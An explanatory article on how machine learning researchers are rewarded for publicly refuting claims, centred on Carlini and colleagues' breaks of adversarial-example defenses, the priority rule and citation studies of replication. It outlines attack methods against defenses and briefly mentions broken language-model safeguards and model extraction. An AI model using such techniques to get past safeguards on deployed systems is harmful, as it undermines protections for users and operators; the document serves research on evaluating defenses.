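# Reputational rewards for publicly refuting claims in machine learning research

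## What counts as a refutation in machine learning, and what is the critic rewarded with?

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs get better at a task by fitting themselves to data, without a programmer writing the rules. Researchers publish many claims, for instance that one training method beats another or that a technique keeps patients' records private, and some of those claims are false. Critics who challenge such claims in public are usually rewarded with standing among other researchers rather than money. That standing improves their chances of citations, prizes and jobs. How much checking the field gets depends a good deal on how well this reward works.

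### Refutation, critique and replication

A refutation is a public argument or experiment meant to show that a specific published claim is false or unsupported. A typical one targeted "Privacy for Free", which won an Outstanding Paper award at a leading conference in 2022. The paper claimed that dataset condensation, which shrinks a training set to a much smaller artificial one, yields models that are both accurate and private. According to Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini and two colleagues ran statistical tests in which the method gave no more privacy than a naive baseline, and they showed that a standard older method did better. They also objected that the proof assumed something stronger than the result it was supposed to establish, which made the theorem vacuous.

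A critique is broader than a refutation, covering any public challenge to a claim. It may object to the framing, the assumptions or the missing evidence without showing that anything is false. Carlini also wrote a critique of this kind, in a 2020 blog post about InstaHide, a method for keeping training data private that had just won second place in the Bell Labs Prize. He complained that its inventors had described an algorithm and called it private "without ever saying what that means", and argued that this left no definite claim to refute.

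The two can be hard to tell apart. Several papers, one of them in *Nature*, led readers to expect that generative models would degrade quickly when trained on the output of earlier models. Later researchers accepted that this follows if each new model learns only from the previous model's output. But they disputed that assumption, and found little or no degradation when they trained on a mixture of real and synthetic data. Schaeffer and several of his co-authors wrote some of that later work, so their account of who was right comes from one party to the dispute.

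A replication is an attempt by other people to obtain a published result again, whether or not it succeeds. In 2019 the computer scientist Edward Raff reported an attempt to reimplement 255 papers and identified which features of a paper went with success. Raff, Benaroch and colleagues (2024), in *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?*, distinguish two kinds of replication. A second team can rerun the original code on the original data, or it can write its own code, perhaps with new data, and see whether it gets a similar result. The second kind takes far more work, and they consider it badly understudied. About 16% of the 101 papers on scientific rigor that they reviewed dealt mainly with it. A failed replication becomes a refutation only when the second team argues in public that the fault lies in the original claim, since the team may have made a mistake itself.

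### The vocabulary of security and safety

Refutation is most established in security research, where some people have built careers on breaking other people's methods, and much of the vocabulary comes from there. A defense is a method whose inventors claim that it keeps a model reliable or private when someone tries to make it fail. The privacy technique in "Privacy for Free" was one. An attack is a procedure that tries to make the defended model fail in the way the inventors said it would not. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the particular defense. The threat model is the statement of what an attacker is assumed to know, want and be able to do. Without one, an inventor can dismiss any successful attack as outside the scope of the defense. Carlini made a similar criticism of InstaHide.

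A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. When it releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, a report on the model's tests, risks and safeguards. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Either document may contain safety claims, which are public statements that a model is safe enough in some respect or lacks a dangerous capability. In principle, a critic can refute these like any other claims.

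### How results get published, and why errors stay

Machine learning researchers often post a paper online as a preprint, before anyone has reviewed it, and then submit it to a conference. Researchers in most sciences publish mainly in journals, but those in machine learning strongly prefer conferences, which are faster and bring more readers. The best known are NeurIPS (Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations).

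Other researchers review the submissions without pay. Some volunteer, and others must review because they submitted papers themselves. Schaeffer and colleagues know of only two incentives to review well. A conference may give its best reviewers free registration, and it may reject the papers of authors who review carelessly, though organisers seldom do so. Reviewers have a few weeks to finish their reviews. Schaeffer and colleagues cite a news site's figure of over 27,000 submissions to NeurIPS in 2025, about ten times as many as less than a decade before. The supply of qualified reviewers has grown much more slowly. Under those conditions reviewers can catch a muddled argument or a missing comparison, but they will rarely catch an error that shows up only when someone reruns the experiments.

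A flawed paper accepted at a large machine learning conference tends to stay in the proceedings. Journal editors can retract an article or attach a correction to it, but these conferences have no standing board that can remove a paper after acceptance, and generally no procedure for outsiders to attach a correction. Nobody can compel authors to withdraw a paper, and by custom they do not, even when they admit the mistake. ICLR allows public comments on its papers, but few people read them and no expert has to check them.

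The 2014 paper introducing Doc2Vec, a method for turning documents into lists of numbers, has nearly 14,000 citations. One of its two authors has said publicly that its results were not reproducible, but a newcomer could learn this only by piecing together comments scattered over the internet. Schaeffer and colleagues, who want conferences to open a special track for refutations, admit that they rely partly on anecdote and personal experience because so little systematic evidence exists. With or without the anecdotes, if no institution can correct the record, corrections have to come from individuals who choose to spend their time on them.

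### The forms that reputation takes

Several groups reward critics. Other researchers cite their work, and hiring committees and funders read the citation total as a rough measure of influence. Conference committees give awards, from best-paper prizes down to the "oral" and "spotlight" labels that mark a paper as better than merely accepted. Universities and companies offer jobs and promotions, and may care less about citation counts than about whether the work shows a skill they need. Workshop and seminar organisers invite critics to speak.

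Readers can give a critic an online following within hours, without a committee, so it is the easiest reward for a critic to win and the least reliable sign that the critic is right. Schaeffer and colleagues complain that an author's personal reach, rather than the validity of the argument, can decide disputes on social media.

The philosopher Felipe Romero also lists eponymy, the naming of a discovery after its discoverer, as a reward. Critics are unlikely to get it, since a broken method keeps the name its inventors gave it.

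### The priority rule

All these groups more or less follow a rule that the sociologist Robert Merton described in 1957. The first person or team to make a discovery gets the credit, and whoever comes second gets little or none. Merton thought that a scientist's only property in a discovery was "the recognition by others of the scientist's distinctive part" in it. Romero (2017), in *Novelty vs. Replicability*, adds that in the twentieth century scientists came to establish priority by publishing in peer-reviewed venues, and that their prestige now rises with the venue's prestige and with the citations that follow.

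Economists have found good reasons to reward scientists with credit for published discoveries. Dasgupta and David (1994), in *Toward a new economics of science*, treated this arrangement as an answer to the difficulty of supervising research. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a scientist is working hard, so a salary alone would pay the idle and the diligent alike, but other scientists can inspect a published discovery. The arrangement also encourages scientists to share their findings, because they earn no credit for unpublished results. The philosophers Philip Kitcher and Michael Strevens went further and argued that competition for credit spreads researchers sensibly over projects. If everyone works on the most promising project, each can expect only a small share of the credit, so some will move to a less promising one that the field also needs somebody to try.

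Romero objects that this defense of the rule assumes the winner has made a real contribution. Peer reviewers check whether an experiment looks sound but do not repeat it, so the winner gets credit before anyone knows whether the finding holds up, and often it does not. In a large test of published psychology, only around 39% of findings replicated. When scientists at the biotechnology company Amgen tried to repeat 53 landmark studies in preclinical cancer research, they succeeded with 11%.

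Checking would expose such findings, but it may earn a scientist little credit. A successful replication earns little because the result is no longer new. A failed one should in theory earn the scientist credit for being the first to prove the original wrong, and Kitcher expected this credit to be greatest when the original came from somebody famous. Romero argues that in practice a failed replication is hard to publish. Statistically it is a null result, a failure to find an effect, which is usually inconclusive. Editors also prefer novelty. After the psychologist Daryl Bem published apparent evidence of extrasensory perception in 2011, another group repeated the work in three laboratories and found no effect. The journal that had published Bem's article rejected their paper on the grounds that it did not accept direct replications, successful or not.

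The penalty for coming second is smaller than Merton's rule suggests, at least in the one field where economists have measured it closely. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied structural biology, where teams work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and a public database records when each team finished. They found 1,611 races in which two or more teams had independently completed the same structure before any of them published. The losing papers received 21% fewer citations than the winners, which still gave them 44% of the pair's total. Most of the gap arose because losers were published in less prestigious journals, and within the same journal it shrank to 4%. Well-known laboratories took 65% of the citations when they beat obscure ones, but obscure laboratories took only 46% when they beat well-known ones.

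This doesn't show that deliberate replication is rewarded nearly as well as discovery, because the losing teams had set out to do original work and finished it before they learned they were late. Papers scooped before submission to a top journal almost never got into one. The structural biologists Hill and Stein surveyed also expected losers to receive 59% fewer citations than winners, nearly three times the measured penalty. A researcher who believes that will avoid work somebody has already done. Machine learning may differ in either direction, because its questions seldom have a single right answer the way questions about protein structure do.

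The priority rule rewards refutations more than replications, and in some parts of machine learning much more. Suppose the inventors of a defense claim that no attacker within their threat model can make the model fail, and a critic makes it fail. One clear success is enough to refute the claim, other people can verify it, and the critic can get credit for being first. The field can therefore reward the refutation like any other discovery. But under the same rule, a researcher who spends just as long on a sound defense and fails to break it gets almost no credit.

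### Who benefits from a refutation, and who pays for it

Economists call something a public good if one person's use of it leaves no less for others and it is hard to exclude people who don't pay. Romero notes that published findings are public goods, and refutations are too. A refutation helps everyone who would have relied on the false claim, but the critic alone puts in the time and computing, and sometimes faces ill will from the people who made the claim.

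A refutation can save the field far more time than it saves the critic. Suppose, as an invented example, that forty research groups would each waste two weeks on a false claim, and that refuting it takes ten weeks. The refutation saves the field eighty weeks, but it saves the critic only two, and only if he was going to use the claim himself. He also doesn't know beforehand that the claim is false. Let *p* be the probability that it is false, *N* the number of groups that would rely on it, *w* the time each would lose if it were false, and *c* the time needed to check it. On average, the field gains from the check when *p* × *N* × *w* is greater than *c*. A critic who cares only about credit instead compares *p* × *r*, where *r* is the credit for a successful refutation, with the credit he could expect from spending the same time on something new. The harm done by the false claim affects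 his decision only to the extent that it raises *r*.

Schaeffer and colleagues describe a refutation that was not adequately rewarded. In 2024 a group proposed a new optimizer, the procedure that adjusts a model during training, and reported that it beat the usual optimizer. Another researcher found that the group had not tuned the usual optimizer properly. He said publicly that the field would not value a paper clarifying this, and he documented the finding only on Twitter.

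An error can also persist in later work after someone corrects it, because tracing its consequences is a public good too. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI published a formula for how far a model's answers shift when one draws several and keeps the best. The formula expresses the shift as a KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Later studies built on the formula, but other researchers then showed that it gives only a loose upper bound, not the exact value the OpenAI group had presented. As far as Schaeffer and colleagues know, nobody has checked whether the correct calculation changes the results of the original studies.

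Credit comes mostly from other researchers, who give it for work they notice and can use. But the people who rely on a claim may not be researchers. Customers and government officials, for example, may act on a frontier developer's safety claim without ever citing a paper or sitting on a prize committee, so a critic who saved them from a mistake would get nothing from them. It is therefore unclear whether credit without payment draws enough critique, or draws it to the right claims.

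## How did breaking published defenses become a path to recognition?

Researchers have gained the most recognition for refuting published claims in adversarial robustness, the study of how well models perform when someone deliberately tampers with their input. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that changes to a photograph too small for a person to notice could make an image classifier put it in the wrong category. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. Attackers might use the same method to cause errors in a self-driving car or get malware past a filter, so researchers soon began to propose defenses.

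Researchers who propose a defense usually claim that the model still classifies a certain share of test pictures correctly when tampering stays within a fixed limit. The limit may be, for instance, that no color value, on a scale from 0 to 1, changes by more than 0.031, which is about 8 of the 256 steps in an ordinary digital image. A picture *x* with the correct label *y* is safe only if the model answers *y* for every altered picture *x′* within the limit. Nobody can check them all, so researchers run an attack that searches for an *x′* on which the model fails. An attack may miss some failures, so the measured accuracy is an upper bound on the true accuracy. If one attack fools the model on 60 pictures out of 100, the true accuracy is at most 40%, and a better attack may show that it is lower. Researchers who try only weak attacks can therefore report high accuracy for a defense that does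 nothing.

### Defensive distillation

At the 2016 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading computer security conference, Nicolas Papernot and colleagues presented a defense called defensive distillation. They trained one network, recorded the probability it gave to each category, and trained a second network to reproduce those probabilities instead of the plain labels. They hoped this would remove the blind spots that attackers exploited. Distillation reduced the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%.

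In July 2016 Carlini, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, and his adviser posted a short note, *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016). They made a few small changes to a standard attack and tried it on pictures of handwritten digits. The distilled network misread 96.4% of the pictures as a digit of their choosing, and they had to alter only 4.7% of the pixels on average. Distillation had enlarged the numbers that enter the network's final step, which made the unmodified attack stall but left the network as easy to fool as before. In the same month, *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) reported that the defense also withstood a second existing attack. The two results are compatible, since nobody had designed either of the older attacks with distillation in mind.

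The full refutation came in August, when *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) introduced three new attacks, one for each common way of measuring how much an image has changed. All three succeeded on every image, whether or not the network was distilled. Carlini and Wagner put their code online and said they hoped that inventors of later defenses would use the attacks as a benchmark.

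In *Reflecting on "Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks"*, Carlini (2022) recalls that he and Wagner thought their attack was too simple to be impressive and planned to send the paper to a workshop. When the workshop postponed its deadline, they submitted it to Euro S&P, a more respected venue, instead. One reviewer wrote only one sentence, saying in effect that this was not a security paper. In the final reviews, the reviewers complained of "no real insights" and limited novelty, and the conference rejected the paper. It appeared in 2017 at IEEE S&P, which had also published the defense it refuted.

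Five years later, by Carlini's own account, the refutation was the sixth most cited paper ever to appear at a computer security conference. The computer scientist Konrad Rieck used to rank papers from the main security conferences by citations. A 1993 cryptography paper was first when Boing Boing described his ranking in *Ranking the most influential computer security papers ever published* (2018). By autumn 2024, the refutation was first in his *Top-100 Security Papers* with 9,843 citations, about 2.6 times as many as defensive distillation, the defense it refuted, which was sixteenth with 3,786.

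Carlini distrusts citation counts as a measure of importance. He points out that his paper has more citations than the papers that introduced differential and linear cryptanalysis, two basic methods of breaking ciphers, though he considers each of those papers about a hundred times more important than his own.

### Nine defenses at one conference

Researchers kept proposing defenses anyway. Carlini (2018) put the number of papers at over 200 in *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses*. Most researchers tested their defenses only against existing attacks, the same mistake the distillation group had made.

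The next large refutation began in 2017, when Anish Athalye, a researcher at MIT, emailed Carlini and asked him to break a method that Athalye was preparing to submit to ICLR 2018. Carlini broke it, and the two realised that a more general version of the attack would also break other people's defenses.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, studied nine defenses that ICLR had accepted that year and that were claimed to be robust against a white-box attacker. Such an attacker knows everything about the model and the defense except the outcome of random choices made while it runs. The study left out two papers that offered mathematical proofs and one that assumed a less informed attacker. The three researchers kept to the threat model in each original paper, so the inventors could not object that the critics had tested a different claim.

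Seven of the nine defenses depended on what the critics called obfuscated gradients. A gradient shows how the model's error would change if each pixel changed slightly. Standard attacks follow it in small steps towards a picture that the model gets wrong. The seven defenses made the gradient useless, some by design and some by accident. For example, one defense replaced smooth pixel values with abrupt jumps, and two others added randomness. Adversarial examples still existed, but standard attacks could no longer find them. The critics approximated the jumps with smooth functions and averaged over the randomness. They broke six defenses completely and the seventh partly.

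The gap between the original figures and the new ones was often large, as the cases for which Athalye and colleagues give both numbers show:

| Defense | Accuracy under the inventors' strongest attack | Accuracy under the critics' attack |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding (pixel values turned into strings of zeros and ones) | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding plus training on adversarial examples | 80% | 30% |
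| Transforming the image before classifying it | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend (a second model "purifies" the image) | 46% | 9% |

The inventors of the resizing defense had considered a stronger attack that covered more of the random choices, but dismissed it as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues carried out an attack of that kind. They also tested thermometer encoding, which lowered the accuracy of models trained on adversarial examples from about 50% to 30%.

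Two defenses held up. One was the same training on adversarial examples, as developed by Aleksander Mądry's group at MIT, which kept 47% accuracy under attack. Mądry's group had already run all the checks that the critics recommended. The other was a variant with a much weaker claim, about 16% accuracy under a smaller permitted change to the input, and the critics could not push accuracy below that figure.

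Recognition came faster this time. The paper went online in February 2018, and ICML gave it a best paper award that summer, about three months after the ICLR conference where the defenses had appeared. The award came with a second talk, to the whole conference, in which Carlini explained how to test a defense properly. A 2023 textbook, *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, presents the three kinds of obfuscated gradients as a formal definition.

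### Thirteen more defenses

Two years later, Carlini wanted to know whether researchers had learned the lesson, and expected that they had. For *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues picked thirteen defenses from recent ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS conferences, each illustrating a different idea. They reported on every defense they had initially selected, whether or not their attacks succeeded. Mądry, whose defense had survived in 2018, was one of the four authors.

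The critics broke all thirteen defenses, cutting each model's accuracy well below what the inventors had reported. For most, accuracy fell to that of a model without the defense. Before submitting the paper, the critics wrote to all the inventors and offered to share code or examples. All but one group acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the other did not reply.

The inventors had tested their defenses harder than their predecessors had. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of defenses tested against adaptive attacks went from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. In a companion post, *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, Carlini (2020) counts only three of the thirteen defenses whose inventors had not tried an adaptive attack. But many of the inventors had reused an attack that broke some earlier defense, without working out what would break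 their own. The defenses also failed in the same way as the ones from 2018, because they only obstructed the attacker's search. Carlini was most worried that the inventors had argued at length that their defenses did not do this.

This third round seems to have brought less recognition than the first two. None of the six best-paper awards that Carlini lists on his home page was for it. The critics say they needed no new techniques, because the tools for testing these defenses properly already existed. They wrote the paper largely as a tutorial and included their false starts. If prize committees reward novelty, the third demonstration of much the same lesson was bound to do worse than the first, even though it covered more defenses and found a more worrying result.

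Similarly, in October 2025 a group that included Carlini and Florian Tramèr reported that most of the twelve published language model defenses it tested failed against attackers who adapted to them.

### What became of the critics

Carlini has written more than the others about where this work led him. He finished his doctorate in 2018 and joined Google Brain, an AI research group that later merged into Google DeepMind. In *Career Update* (2025), he explained that he left for Anthropic in March 2025 because getting permission to publish had become much harder at Google. Several funders were interested in backing a security nonprofit if he started one, and he briefly considered applying for a university post. He chose Anthropic instead, mainly because he wanted to influence the design of frontier models before their release, and he admits that the company gave him assurances that others might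 not get.

Nicholas Carlini originally committed to a year at Anthropic. In 2026 the programmer Simon Willison relayed a report that Carlini was among the Anthropic staff meeting officials at the US Commerce Department. MATS, a program that trains AI safety researchers, lists him in its profile as an Anthropic research scientist and remarks that "he likes to break things". His reputation for finding fault with other people's work has evidently not prevented him from finding employment.

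Breaking published defenses established Carlini's name, but most of his later prizes, including at least four of the six on his home page, were for other work. One, from the USENIX Security conference in 2021, was for showing how an attacker could tamper with a certain kind of training data. Another, in 2023, was for a way of auditing privacy guarantees. The other two came from ICML in 2024, and Carlini's *List of Publications* names Tramèr as a co-author of both. In one, the team extracted part of a commercial language model through its public interface. In the other, Tramèr, Gautam Kamath and Carlini questioned whether a model trained on text scraped from the web should be called private.

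Some of his collaborators had already made their names with other work, so not all their standing comes from refutation. David Wagner was well known long before 2016. Wagner's 2000 paper with two colleagues on searching encrypted data is ninth in Rieck's ranking, with 5,129 citations. Tramèr, who was at Stanford when the 2020 paper appeared, had already co-written a much-cited paper on stealing models.

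### Successes, luck and timing

These are the successes, so they cannot show how much recognition critics get on average. Carlini's list of papers on adversarial examples had 13,697 entries when he stopped updating it in September 2025, according to Waseda University's *New pages*. The university's security researchers have continued it with a classifier trained on his entries, adding another 2,806 by September 2026. Many of those papers present defenses or theory rather than refutations, but the celebrated attack papers are still a tiny part of the literature. Nobody has counted how many refutations went unread, or how many attacks failed and never became papers.

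Even Carlini has failed far more often than his prizes suggest. He says in *How to win a best paper award* (Carlini, 2026) that he starts about five times as many papers as he finishes. Conferences had rejected most of his award-winning papers at least once, and one four times. A student with less confidence, or less time left on a grant, might have given up after the second rejection.

He attributes the 2016 paper mostly to luck. Attackers had done similar things to older kinds of models, but the boom in deep learning had just made the subject exciting, and few people had yet tried the easy ideas. He also happened to have spent the first half of his doctorate learning to write attack papers. He thinks somebody else would have written this one just as well if he hadn't, but under the priority rule he still got the credit.

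Rieck's ranking supports him on timing. Six of the sixteen most cited papers in autumn 2024 were about machine learning, and all six dated from 2016 or 2017. They include papers on training models privately and on detecting whose data a model had learned from, topics unrelated to refuting defensive distillation. Security researchers who moved into machine learning in those two years could collect citations from a field that was about to grow enormously.

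The opportunity for recognition has since shifted from image defenses to chatbot safeguards. Carlini says that he is better at breaking image defenses now than he was a decade ago, but that he will win no more awards for it because the field has explored the problem thoroughly. Someone who copied his early career today would probably do much worse. By mid-2025, two 2024 papers on how people get around chatbot safeguards had joined the 2017 refutation in the top three of the age-adjusted ranking in *Influential Security Papers*, compiled by Rieck's group at TU Berlin.

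### Why refutation pays in this field

Other researchers could readily recognise these refutations as valuable partly because the inventors of defenses commit to exact numbers. Athalye and colleagues give a model example of a complete claim, that a classifier keeps 90% accuracy when no color value changes by more than 0.031 and the attacker has full access. If a critic brings the accuracy down to 10% under those conditions, there is little left to dispute. Carlini complained that InstaHide, by contrast, made no definite privacy claim to test.

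Refuting such a claim also takes little effort. Inventors test their defenses on a few standard image collections that anyone can download, and they increasingly publish their code. In 2018 only four of the nine ICLR groups had released everything, so Athalye and colleagues rebuilt the defenses themselves and published the results. By 2020 code for all thirteen defenses was available publicly or on request. Carlini and three colleagues broke those thirteen in about two months, or less than five days per defense. In 2023 Carlini broke a defense published at IEEE S&P that year, using a language model to write all of the code.

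A critic who checked a published defense was also very likely to find that its claim was false. Seven of nine defenses had failed in 2018 and then thirteen of thirteen, although the second group was not a random sample. Carlini attributes much of this to the inventors' incentives. Someone who has spent six months building a defense gains nothing by breaking it, because a conference will not publish a defense that doesn't work. Reviewers could not catch every mistake either, because each large conference was receiving between fifty and a hundred defenses at a time and there were too few experts to read them.

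Refutations also earned unusually high credit because the critics' attacks were useful to other people. Anyone who proposes a new defense has to test it against the strongest attacks available, and will cite the papers those attacks came from. By 2020, Tramèr and colleagues could list the attacks from the 2016 and 2018 papers as standard background. Other researchers even named the 2016 attacks "C&W attacks" after Carlini and Wagner, a kind of credit that critics usually don't get. Carlini and Wagner had left their method unnamed because it seemed wrong to rename gradient descent. Carlini now regrets not naming it, since a simpler attack with a memorable name later displaced it.

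Papernot's citations suggest that an attack's usefulness matters more than whether it refuted someone. He was first author of two attack papers from the same period as defensive distillation, and neither was mainly a refutation of a published defense. They had 4,924 and 4,175 citations in Rieck's ranking, compared with 3,786 for defensive distillation. A critic who proves a claim false but produces nothing others can use should expect fewer citations than Carlini and Wagner got.

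Security researchers also traditionally treat a successful attack as a contribution in its own right. The papers that revealed Spectre and Meltdown, two serious processor flaws, are both among the ranking's hundred most cited, with 3,079 and 1,901 citations. The tradition didn't help at Euro S&P, where at least one reviewer did not regard machine learning as a security subject. But Carlini was trained in that tradition, and the largest early prize for his kind of work came from ICML, a machine learning conference. Evidently machine learning researchers will honor someone for breaking their methods, at least when the result is clear and the subject is fashionable.

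### The comparison with cryptanalysis

Cryptographers have organised this kind of scrutiny much more deliberately. In 1997 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited designers anywhere to submit ciphers for the government's new encryption standard. It accepted fifteen candidates in 1998, and cryptographers spent the next two years attacking them in public before NIST chose the winner. The designers had reason to join in, because finding a weakness in a rival cipher improved their own chances. Teams whose ciphers survived also gained, since NIST gave great weight to security.

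Cryptographers also learned long ago that resisting known attacks proves very little. Carlini explains this to machine learning researchers with a toy cipher that moves every letter thirteen places along the alphabet. Anyone can read the message by moving the letters back. Switching to fourteen places defeats the old attack, but the new cipher is no more secure, because the attacker can move the letters back fourteen places instead. Defensive distillation and most of the ICLR defenses similarly stopped existing attacks but failed once attackers adapted to them.

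In the USENIX Security talk *Lessons Learned from Evaluating the Robustness of Defenses to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini (2019) compared how these defenses are tested with practice in older branches of security. One large difference is that entrants in a cipher competition know experts will attack their design before anybody adopts it. Most machine learning defenses are published after a few reviewers have read them, and outsiders attack them afterwards, if they choose to.

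## Do refutations get published, cited and rewarded with jobs elsewhere in machine learning?

A few critics outside security research have won the highest prizes in machine learning. Most corrections seem to bring far less reward, though much of the evidence is critics' accounts of their own disappointments.

### Critiques that won prizes

In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network learns by trial and error, for instance by playing a video game many thousands of times. Researchers compare training algorithms by the scores the networks reach. Chance affects those scores considerably, so the same algorithm may do well on one training run and badly on the next. But each run is expensive, so research groups tended to do only a handful and report the average.

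In 2021, *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, by Rishabh Agarwal and four colleagues, questioned the value of such comparisons. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, Agarwal's group evaluated more than 16 prominent publications, some six years old, and concluded that many of the new algorithms were not the improvements their inventors had claimed. NeurIPS gave the paper an Outstanding Paper award. Agarwal's group also recommended reporting a range of plausible scores instead of a single average, and released software for doing so. Anyone proposing a new algorithm could use the software and cite the paper, much as inventors of defenses cite the attacks they test against.

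Schaeffer and colleagues consider this case a failure as well as a success. The field had spent years and a great deal of computing on partly illusory progress, and they think critics spoke up only once the damage was too large to ignore.

NeurIPS gave the same award in 2023 to Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford for *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* Other researchers had reported that language models acquire some abilities suddenly, failing a task almost completely until they pass a certain size. If so, nobody could predict from today's models what the next one could do. The three argued that many of these jumps came from the way researchers had scored the answers.

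Suppose an answer has *L* symbols, and the model gets each one right with probability *p*, independently of the others. If the answer counts only when every symbol is right, the model's expected score is *p* to the power *L*. As *p* rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the score for a five-symbol answer goes from 3% to 17% to 59%. For a twenty-symbol answer, the score is still below 0.1% when *p* is 0.7, and then reaches 12% at 0.9. A graph of these scores shows a long flat stretch followed by a sudden rise, even though the model improved smoothly. When the critics switched to measures that gave partial credit, the jumps they examined largely disappeared.

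They disputed the inference that something abrupt had happened inside the model, but did not show that anyone had measured the original scores wrongly. A user who needs all of a long answer to be right will still see models go from useless to useful over a fairly short range of sizes.

Conferences also accept critiques that don't win prizes. Schaeffer and colleagues mention one from 2018, in which Shibani Santurkar and others disputed the usual explanation of why batch normalization, a popular training technique, works.

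The two prize-winning papers probably did well because each addressed a belief that many research groups shared and gave readers something they could use in their own work. Readers could value them without caring whether one particular paper was wrong. A critic who finds a mistake in one group's experiment usually offers readers less.

### Corrections that earned little

Reviewers who never relied on the original paper may not care much that it is wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues say this indifference is common, and that it makes a refutation harder to publish and even less likely to win an award. They give the example of the researcher Andreas Kirsch, who had to argue hard against indifferent reviewers before *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) accepted his critique, even though the journal explicitly invites reproducibility studies. Less often, a reviewer opposes a refutation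 because of ties to the criticised work.

Schaeffer himself used ICLR's public comments in 2024 to argue that a submission had deliberately suppressed evidence against its conclusion. The area chair, who oversees a paper's reviews and recommends a decision, rejected the paper. Others overruled the area chair, and ICLR accepted the paper with a Spotlight distinction.

The researcher who left his optimizer correction on Twitter never submitted it for peer review. If others share his view that the field would not value such a paper, conferences will receive few refutations, and organisers may conclude that there is little demand for publishing them.

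Criticism posted only on social media also gives the original authors an advantage. Their paper has passed peer review, so they can dismiss criticism that has not and wait for people to lose interest. Schaeffer and colleagues think junior researchers suffer most from this. If a junior researcher fails to reproduce a result from a famous laboratory, the researcher or a supervisor may blame the researcher's lack of skill.

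These stories come from people who have written refutations and want them to count for more. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that each story probably has another side. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo had won one of the field's best-known prizes for a critique two years before they co-wrote the 2025 paper that makes the complaint. Bitterness at being overlooked therefore doesn't fully explain their complaint, but their careers also show that the field sometimes rewards critics well.

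### Citations to critics

Schaeffer and colleagues give only one figure for citations to a critique, from a dispute about adversarial examples. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues published "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features", arguing that models are easy to fool because they pick up real patterns in the data that people can't see. Preetum Nakkiran replied with "Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too" in *Distill*, a peer-reviewed online journal. By 2025 his reply had about 2% as many citations as the original.

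That seems very low compared with the refutation of defensive distillation, which has 2.6 times as many citations as its target. Both disputes were about adversarial examples, so a critic may get little credit even in a field that honors refutation. Carlini and Wagner supplied attacks that later researchers needed for their own experiments, while Nakkiran offered a counterargument to one paper's explanation. He also published it in a journal that is much less visible than the large conferences.

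But 2% may still be a decent number of citations. If the original had 2,000, the reply would have 40, which many ordinary papers never reach, and a short reply takes less work than most papers. A critic should compare a refutation with whatever else he could write in the same time. The original's citations matter to him only because refuting a famous paper brings more readers.

Rebuttals also tend to be cited less than the original articles in other sciences. *Do Rebuttals Affect Future Science?* (2011), by Jeannette Banobi, Trevor Branch and Ray Hilborn, followed seven prominent disputes in fisheries and aquatic science and found that the original articles received 17 times as many citations as the rebuttals. The same caution applies, since the originals were already well known.

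### Citations to reproducible papers

Economists and computer scientists have done larger studies of a related question, whether papers that replicate get more citations than papers that don't. Marta Serra-Garcia and Uri Gneezy reported in 2021 that papers that replicate get fewer. They compared the citations of papers whose findings had and hadn't held up in three large replication projects, in psychology, economics and the social sciences. If they were right, authors would do better to publish striking results than sound ones.

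In *Does the Market of Citations Reward Reproducible Work?*, Raff (2022) tried to confirm Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's conclusion and could not. They had described 80 papers, but Raff found 139 entries in their data. Even with their help, he could not work out how they had chosen the 80, so he used all 139.

He also objected to their statistical method. They had used a Poisson model, which assumes that the variance of the counts equals their mean. Citation counts vary far more, because a few papers get thousands of citations and most get few. In this data the mean was 438 and the variance 504,639. Assuming too little variation tends to make chance differences look meaningful.

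Raff ran the comparison six times, using two statistical models, two sources of citation counts and, in some runs, additional papers from medicine. Papers that failed to replicate did not have more citations in any of the six runs. But he found no clear relationship between replicability and citations with counts from Google Scholar, while replicable papers had more citations with counts from Semantic Scholar. The two sources agreed closely on individual papers, so a fault in the comparison caused the different results.

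He had pooled all the fields, as the earlier study had, which can distort the comparison. Suppose every economics paper gets 400 citations and every psychology paper gets 100, whether or not it replicates, and that eight of ten economics papers replicate but only four of ten psychology papers do. The replicable papers then average 300 citations and the others 175, even though replication has no effect on citations. With other numbers, pooling could make the replicable papers look less cited than the others.

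Raff's solution was to estimate the effect separately for each field and to model citations year by year over a decade. At its core is the equation

log *μ* = *b* + *β* × *r*

where *μ* is the basic yearly citation rate of a paper, *b* is the usual level in its field, and *r* is 1 if the paper replicated and 0 if it did not. Replicable papers in that field therefore get *e* to the power *β* times as many citations as the rest. He let each field have its own *β*, but assumed that the values would be somewhat alike, which steadies the estimate for a field with few papers. The model also allows the rate to grow or shrink as a paper ages.

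He found no relationship in psychology, economics or the social sciences, and a positive one in medicine. The results no longer depended on which index he used. The model accounted for 19% to 41% of the variation in citations, whereas the better of the two simple models had accounted for less than 1%.

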